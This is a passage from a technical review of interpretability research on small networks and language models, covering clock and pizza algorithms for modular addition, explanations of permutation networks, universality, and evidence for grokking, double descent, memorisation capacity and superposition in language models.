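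Limited variety can also make several explanations fit equally well. In CoinRun, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues point out that if the predicted chance of success should rise by 2% there, a network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result.

They tested some of their readings by editing the weights. Removing the feature that seemed to detect saws raised the share of levels lost to saws from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures barely changed. But when they made the saws invisible to the original network, it lost 32.2% of levels to them. The reading was correct but incomplete, since the network must have had other ways of detecting saws.

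### The clock and the pizza

Zhong and colleagues found two methods for modular addition, which differ in how they combine the numbers' positions on a circle. The Fourier algorithm, which they call the clock, multiplies sines and cosines. The other method, the pizza, starts from the midpoint between the two positions.

On a 12-hour clock face, for example, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4 modulo 12. The midpoint of each pair lies on the line that joins 2 and 8. Every possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from the line on which the midpoint lies. In general, the midpoint is:

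cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Here w is the frequency multiplied by 2π/p, as before. The network still has to double the angle w(a + b)/2, which it can do without multiplying its inputs because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The two methods give answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

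The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always at the centre. The pairs 11 and 5, and 12 and 6, have different sums but the same midpoint. Using several circles helps, because numbers opposite each other on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network trained on addition modulo 59, its accuracy was 33%. With three circles, it was 91%.

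They used two measures to tell the methods apart. The first, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between a score's responses to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. In the pizza method, the responses are identical because only the sum of the embeddings matters. In the clock method, the response to one input depends on the other.

The second, distance irrelevance, uses the score of the correct answer for each pair:

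q = (average standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b) / (standard deviation among all pairs)

A low q means that the score depends mostly on a − b, as in the pizza algorithm. A transformer with its attention fixed to a constant had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a q of 0.17, while an ordinary transformer had a gradient symmetricity of 0.33 and a q of 0.85. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the constant-attention transformer's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

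Zhong and colleagues then mixed fixed and trained attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention used the pizza algorithm and those with mostly trained attention used the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed more trained attention to switch to the clock.

### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one clock and one pizza. They grouped the neurons by frequency and plotted the inputs to each whole group. If the clock network had already added the angles, the pairs of numbers would lie on a circle. In both networks they filled a disc instead, with over 99% of the variation in two dimensions. Adding two points on a circle, as the pizza network does, produces this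 shape.

The neurons in the clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

This is good evidence that the two networks start the computation in the same way, but their outputs may still differ. Both methods end with waves in a + b, so Nanda and colleagues' ablations, which removed those waves, don't show which method the network used. The fit of the waves is more informative. If the output along some direction followed the pizza formula exactly, cos(w(a + b)) alone would explain 8/π², or 81%, of its variation. Nanda and colleagues measured 93% to 98%, so their transformer's output depended less on a − b than the pizza formula predicts, whatever shape its neurons' inputs had.

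McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a more abstract way to unite the two methods in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number is in both.

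A wave of frequency 11 does something similar modulo 66, because it has the same value for all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, no two numbers share a position on the wave, but numbers that are 6 apart are only 5.4 degrees apart on it. McCracken and colleagues call a run of such neighbours an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and the network combines several frequencies to single out one number. The clock and the pizza are two ways to do this.

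A description this general could fit almost any network, so its predictions matter more than its fit. McCracken and colleagues proved that if the scores are sums of m waves with random frequencies, the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ when:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With a modulus of n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough, and each extra frequency allows a modulus about 3.4 times larger. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks trained modulo 66 were also more likely to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets.

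These experiments also help explain why some networks use every frequency and others only a few. Networks without attention used every frequency when they had one hidden layer and fixed inputs, but far fewer when the researchers added a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer. A network therefore does not need attention to use few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why these changes reduce the number of frequencies.

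### Two explanations of permutation networks

The dispute over permutations in S5 concerns a whole algorithm. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. If ρ(a) is the matrix for permutation a, the score of answer c is:

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

The trace of a matrix, tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. In the simplest representation, each permutation is a 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones, and the trace is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place. If c is the correct product, applying the product and then undoing c leaves all five objects in place, so the trace is 5. For any other c, the trace is at most 3. For modular addition, the same formula gives the Fourier algorithm.

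Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained 85% of the variation in one network's scores. One is a four-dimensional version of the grids, and the other records only whether a permutation is even or odd. Removing the four-dimensional matrix product from the neurons raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network and found no sign that it multiplied matrices, except in the even-or-odd case. They proposed that each neuron checks where a product sends one object. Suppose b moves object 1 to some place, and a then moves whatever is in that place to place 5. The combined permutation sends 1 to 5 only if the two places match. A neuron can test this by adding a number that depends on a to one that depends on b:

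| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from a, if a moves this place to 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number from b, if b moves 1 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero only if the places match. Because ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Checks for all 25 combinations of an object and a final place are enough to identify the product.

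The two explanations predict nearly the same scores. The trace is the number of objects left in place when c is undone after ab, which equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place. In one explanation the network computes this number by multiplying matrices, and in the other by counting shared cosets. A close match between the scores and the trace is therefore evidence for both explanations.

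Stander and colleagues based their argument for cosets on interventions in 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons lowered accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if what matters is whether the two contributions cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which would let one neuron replace two, lowered the average loss from two millionths to less than a trillionth. They considered this hard to explain by matrix multiplication.

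### Testing an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. In the four-dimensional representation, five evenly spaced points represent the five objects, and each permutation's matrix moves these points onto one another. Each neuron measures the positions of two of these points along a fixed direction. The five numbers in the table could be the positions of all five points along that direction.

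This explains both earlier observations. A neuron's value depends on a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues found, but only through the point that the matrix moves into a given position, so the value is constant on cosets. This also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The first needs five points and so at least 25 neurons, one for each pair of points, while the second needs ten points and 100 neurons.

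Interventions alone had not been enough to reach this explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not be correct, and the results changed in the same direction as they had for Stander and colleagues. They conclude that an intervention can give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it.

Researchers have tested explanations of how a network works by using them to prove that the network is accurate. A program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates the smallest lead the correct answer has over any other answer in the ideal network, and the most that differences in the real network's scores could reduce that lead. If the correct answer leads by 5 in the ideal network and the differences can reduce this by at most 3, the real network must also be right. The proof has to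 take less work than checking every input, so an explanation that leaves out too much is of little use.

Across 100 networks, the program took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds to check every input. It proved that accuracy was near 100% for about half of the networks, but gave a lower bound of 0% for the rest, which guarantees nothing. Proofs based on the coset explanation alone gave a lower bound of 0% for every network.

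A failed proof can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the program's estimates were too cautious. Many of the failures here pointed to real gaps in the explanation. In some networks, neurons that should have shared one direction used different ones, and these networks also had a higher loss and larger weights. In others, some of the necessary pairs of points were missing. The simpler tests for matrix entries and cosets missed these gaps in every one of these networks.

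*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) gives a similar warning about networks that keep track of a running product. Finding that such a network groups its inputs in a way that matches a rule does not show that it follows the rule.

### Do different networks learn the same features?

According to the universality hypothesis, networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If this is true, explaining one network helps explain others, including larger ones. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which the features and circuits are the same, from a weak form, in which they follow the same principles but vary in their details.

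Their results support only the weak form. Networks trained on seven different groups all used features from the expected family of representations, but which representations they used varied. Of 50 networks trained on S5 from different random starting points, most learned two representations and some learned more. They usually learned the even-or-odd representation first, but did not always learn simpler representations before complex ones. The lottery between frequencies that He and colleagues described in modular addition gives one reason for such variation.

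McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group learn circuits based on exact or approximate cosets. They tested this only on modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' results for permutations. Wu and colleagues found the coset pattern in every network they examined, which supports the conjecture as a description of neurons. However, networks with the same pattern combined their neurons in different ways, so the findings do not support the conjecture as a full account of the algorithm.

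Even in modular addition, networks with neat circular features may not be typical. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, only 34% of one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, met their definition of circular. The definition was strict, so some of the rest may have come close. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms these networks used. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless cites their work, among others, when it calls circular structure a robust regularity.

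## Do large language models show grokking or double descent?

Double descent occurs in language models when researchers train them on very little text or repeat part of the training text many times. The evidence for grokking is good in small models that learn to combine facts, but weaker for ordinary pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text.

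### Why pretraining differs from the small experiments

Power and colleagues' division network had far more weights than training examples and was trained on each example many thousands of times. Large language models have far fewer weights than training tokens, and are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per weight.

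A model that reads a passage only once cannot fit it first and generalise much later. The passage is new when the model reads it, so the training loss on it already measures generalisation. Memorising it also helps little unless it appears again. Some text is repeated, because web data contains duplicates and developers deliberately reuse sources they consider good.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that double descent and grokking rarely appear in practice. Large studies of language models generally find no second descent as models grow, possibly because ordinary regularisation and early stopping remove the peak in test error. Grokking occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme with more data. The paper argues that on other kinds of data, researchers have had to produce grokking artificially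 by greatly enlarging the starting weights.

They still think the two effects are worth studying, because general theories of deep learning can be tested on them with little compute. But they argue that an explanation has little value if it fits only one effect. To illustrate this, they rounded networks' weights and counted the prime numbers among them. The count closely followed test performance in one example of double descent and one of grokking, but nobody would expect counting primes to help train a better network. They prefer work with wider uses, such as Prieto and colleagues' discovery of rounding errors in the softmax.

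Their argument is strongest for a model's overall test loss. An average over trillions of tokens could still hide a delay in learning one skill, or damage from repeating one source.

### How much text fits in a model

The interpolation threshold of a language model depends on how much it can memorise. Morris and colleagues measured this with random strings of 64 tokens, each token drawn from 2,048 possibilities. A token then carries 11 bits of information and a string carries 704. If a trained model gives a string the probability p, then:

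bits memorised = 704 + log₂ p

The result is 0 for a model that guesses evenly and 704 for one that knows the string perfectly.

They trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on more and more strings. The total the models memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete strings. Song and Ye used the same method on their own small transformers and obtained 0.78 bits per parameter, so the figure is not universal.

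Real text is partly predictable, so Morris and colleagues measured memorisation by subtracting what a reference model, trained on much more text, could predict. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹³⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the trained model has memorised 30 bits of it.

Both kinds of data produced double descent as the dataset grew. Test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. But nothing a model learns from random strings can help it predict new ones, so the loss on new strings can only fall back to the level of guessing, as the model stops making confident mistakes. Double descent can therefore appear even when a model has learned no features that generalise.

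With real text, models did start to generalise, typically once the training set reached about 100,000 passages. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages. This resembles the switch from storing examples to storing features in Henighan and colleagues' toy networks, but the cause may be different, because Jermyn's tests counted against the idea that the toy networks switched because they ran out of room. Morris and colleagues measured only amounts of information, so their results don't show whether memorised passages have their own directions in the activations.

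Morris and colleagues call the start of generalisation "grokking". In their experiments it happens as the dataset grows, rather than after a long delay within one training run.

If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for much larger models, the model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes. Its training text is about 7,000 gigabytes. Even if the text were compressed to a tenth of that size, it would be nearly 200 times larger than what the model could store. Ordinary pretraining is therefore far beyond the peak, which fits Jeffares and van der Schaar's argument.

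### Repeated text can bring the peak back

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared only once, and the other 10% came from a small sample repeated many times.

An intermediate number of repeats did the most harm. When 100 million tokens appeared 100 times each, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text about as well as a normally trained model less than half its size. The damage was greatest when the loss on the repeated text approached zero, much as test error peaks at the interpolation threshold. In runs with 90% repeated tokens, test loss fell, rose and fell again. With 50%, it reached a long plateau instead of rising.

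A short calculation shows why training can favour this damage. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one with 400 million has about 2.2. Memorised text has a loss of zero. Suppose that memorising the repeated 10% makes the larger model as bad as the smaller one on everything else. Its average loss is then

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is still slightly below 2.0. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the harm is greatest when the model can memorise the repeated text but needs a large share of its capacity to do so. A large sample repeated twice is too much to memorise, and a tiny sample repeated thousands of times takes up little room.

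Morris and colleagues' estimate raises a doubt about this. A loss of 2.0 is about 2.9 bits per token, so memorising 100 million tokens takes about 290 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 2.9 billion bits. The repeated text should take up only a tenth of that capacity, yet the model performs as if it had lost half its parameters. It may store text much less efficiently than models trained only to memorise, or the repeats may hurt performance in some other way.

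The damage was uneven. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by repeating the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book 11 times. They also examined induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. These heads are useful for any text, so they are a good example of a circuit that generalises. With only 3% repeated tokens, at the most harmful number of repeats, the losses were equivalent to shrinking the model by these amounts:

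| Measure | Equivalent reduction in model size |
|---|---|
| Predicting new text | At most 15% |
| Finding the earlier match, as induction heads do | 32% on average |
| Copying the paragraph | Up to two-thirds |

The effect was visible in single words in a one-layer model, which copies by a simpler method. The last three times "Potters" appeared in the paragraph, a normally trained model gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot", while the model trained on repeated text gave it less than 4%.

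This is good evidence that memorising can damage a generalising circuit in a language model, just as repeated examples displaced features in Jermyn's toy networks. How it does so is less clear. In a two-layer model, Hernandez and colleagues found no clear evidence that the induction head had become less active or that other heads were interfering with it. They also did not identify where the model stored the memorised text.

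### Delays during pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), Li, Fan and Zhou looked for grokking in ten checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token.

They define grokking as a rise in benchmark performance long after the loss on training text has levelled off. They count a training passage as memorised once its loss is low and stays close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

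The loss on different groups of passages levelled off at different times, and accuracy on similar benchmark questions rose later, with no single jump. The delay was longer for groups whose loss levelled off late. Li and colleagues call this local grokking.

The method makes the result hard to compare with earlier work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage can level off before the model has trained on it. A low loss may then come from generalisation, so the delay may not be a gap between memorising and generalising. Li and colleagues also grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently from then on. Each group's accuracy is bound to rise around that time, so a sharp rise is weak evidence of a sudden change.

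The model may also have seen some of the questions in training. Li and colleagues removed those flagged by a membership test, which uses a model's predictions to guess whether a text was in its training data. But Morris and colleagues found that a simple test of this kind fails on the average passage when a model has far more training data than it can memorise.

Li and colleagues also recorded the sequence of experts that each passage used. After the loss had levelled off, different passages came to use more similar sequences, except in the final layer. This similarity had correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 with benchmark accuracy. But with at most ten checkpoints, any two quantities that change steadily during training can correlate this strongly. The link to accuracy is therefore less secure than the finding that the experts' roles keep changing while the loss is flat.

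Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise this definition for having no validation set and relying on fine-tuned models. They trained small models (35 to 130 million parameters) on about 200 million tokens of web text and tested their grammar. To pass each test, a model has to give a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "Paula references Robert", than to an incorrect one, such as "Paula reference Robert".

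They searched the training text for the phrase that contains the grammatical contrast, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference". If either version appeared, they counted the test as exposed. For five kinds of grammar, in runs of 2,000 steps, accuracy reached 80% on the exposed tests 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the unexposed tests, though one run never reached 80% on the unexposed tests. Random splits of the same sizes usually produced smaller gaps.

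Muckatira and colleagues point out that the unexposed phrases followed grammatical rules that were not new to the models. Phrases that occur in web text also tend to contain more common words, which a model learns sooner, and random splits do not control for this. A phrase counted as exposed even if it first appeared after accuracy had risen. The experiment shows that models learn grammar sooner for some phrases than for others, but not that they memorised those phrases first.

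### Learning to combine facts

The clearest cases of grokking outside arithmetic come from models that learn facts and have to combine them. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The model had to answer two-step questions in a single pass, without writing down the intermediate answer. A real-world equivalent is working out when Barack's wife was born from the facts that his wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964.

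The training set contained every individual fact and many two-step questions. Wang and colleagues tested the model on two kinds of new question. Some combined facts the model had already used in other two-step questions. The rest combined facts it had seen only on their own. Because the world was invented, they could be sure the questions were new.

They use the same definition of grokking as Power and colleagues. The model fitted its training data within about 14,000 steps. At that point, its accuracy on new combinations of the first kind was at most 9.2%, but it was almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. On the second kind, the model still failed after 2 million steps.

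The delay depended on the number of two-step questions per fact. With about seven questions per fact, the delay was long. With 18, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding more entities while keeping this ratio fixed made no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data matters more than its size.

Circuit efficiency can explain this. With 7.2 two-step questions per fact, a model that memorises everything has to store about 314,000 items. A model that works through the steps needs at most two copies of each of the 40,000 facts, or 80,000 items. Adding questions per fact widens this gap, while adding entities increases both totals by the same factor.

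The two copies also explain the failure on the second kind of question. Wang and colleagues replaced activations and observed the effect on the answer. They found that the lower layers look up the intermediate entity (Michelle) and the upper layers look up the final answer (1964). The upper layers don't store facts that the model has never used as a second step.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, used a transformer that applies the same weights repeatedly, so both steps can draw on one copy of the facts. After about a million training steps, it did eventually answer questions about facts it had seen only on their own. When they added training questions that used each of these facts in both positions, the model needed only about 300,000 training steps and used the same two-step method, so grokking was not the only way to learn it.

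In another run, they added questions that used these facts only as the second step. Test accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the readout did not find the intermediate entity in the middle layers. They call this fake grokking. The entity may have been there in a form the readout cannot decode, but the model also failed to combine newly taught facts with old ones. Without further training, even models with the intended circuit could use a new fact only as the first step.

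Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tried the same approach on questions based on Wikipedia. The original data had only 0.5 combined questions per fact, and no late jump occurred. They used a language model to generate more facts and questions, which raised the number of combined questions per fact to 8 for comparisons, such as whether two places are in the same country, and to 6.25 for two-step questions. Some of the generated facts were false.

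On facts the model had not combined during training, its accuracy rose late to 96% for comparisons but reached only 7% for two-step questions. Wang and colleagues had found the same contrast in their invented world. The comparison data started from just 60 questions about places in five countries, and results were worse with full Wikipedia paragraphs than with short statements. Grokking is possible with real facts, but only after researchers reshape the data to encourage it.

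### When do features appear?

To find out when a language model's features form, researchers have to identify them and follow them across checkpoints. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each direction dᵢ is a candidate feature, fᵢ(x) is its strength, and b is a constant. Training reduces the error of this approximation and penalises the total strength of the features, so that most strengths are zero for any given token.

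In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Their largest dictionary had 34 million directions. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also to pictures of it, although they had trained the dictionary only on text. This direction is a good candidate for a generalising feature, because a direction that stored one memorised passage would be unlikely to respond so broadly.

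The dictionaries were incomplete. They explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, and about 65% of the directions in the largest one were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues also studied only the finished model, so they could not tell when its features had formed. A crosscoder extends the method by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints from a model's training at once. Each feature has a direction at every checkpoint, and changes in the length of that direction indicate when the feature appears.

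Muckatira and colleagues chose the concept in advance, which let them track its direction during training without a dictionary. At each checkpoint, they subtracted the activations for incorrect sentences from those for correct ones and averaged the differences over the exposed tests. They then measured how well the resulting direction separated correct from incorrect sentences in the unexposed tests.

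The separation clearly improved during training for three kinds of grammar, but for irregular participles it was good from early on. For one kind of subject–verb agreement, it stayed close to chance even though the model learned to choose the right sentence. In that case, a single direction at the end of the sentence was evidently a poor measure of what the model knew.

The individual differences also spread over more dimensions after accuracy had risen, whereas activations in Truong and colleagues' arithmetic networks concentrated in fewer dimensions before generalisation. The two teams measured different things, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that an early sign of generalisation in arithmetic networks will also work in language models.

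Wang and colleagues' model provides the most detailed timeline. By the time the model had fit its training data, the intermediate entity could be read from its middle layers. During the plateau, this information steadily gained influence on the answer. As in modular addition, the circuit formed gradually while accuracy still lagged. This was a small model in an invented world, so it doesn't establish whether features in large language models usually form the same way.

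### Superposition and model size

Overlapping features may also help explain why language models improve smoothly as they grow. Liu, Liu and Gore (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025) trained toy networks like Elhage and colleagues' on features that occurred with different frequencies. They varied the width m (the number of hidden dimensions) and used weight decay to control how much superposition the networks had.

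With little superposition, a network represents roughly the m most common features and ignores the rest, so its loss depends on how common the ignored ones are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, then:

loss ∝ 1/m^(α − 1)

When α is 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%.

With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. The interference depends on the squared overlap between two feature directions. If many directions of length 1 are spread evenly through a space of width m, this squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. This held for a wide range of feature frequencies, but the loss fell faster when a few features were far more common than the rest.

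Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the readout as its direction. The squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly in proportion to 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m.

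The match in the loss is better evidence than the match in the overlaps, because random directions would also have squared overlaps of about 1/m. But wider models usually have more layers too, which could explain some of the improvement. Tokens are also only the simplest features a language model represents.

The toy networks received new data at every step, so they had no fixed training set to memorise. Their training was therefore closer to ordinary pretraining than that of Henighan and colleagues' networks, and their loss fell steadily, without a peak. Liu and colleagues did not study how the overlapping directions develop during training, so their theory does not predict when a particular feature will appear.
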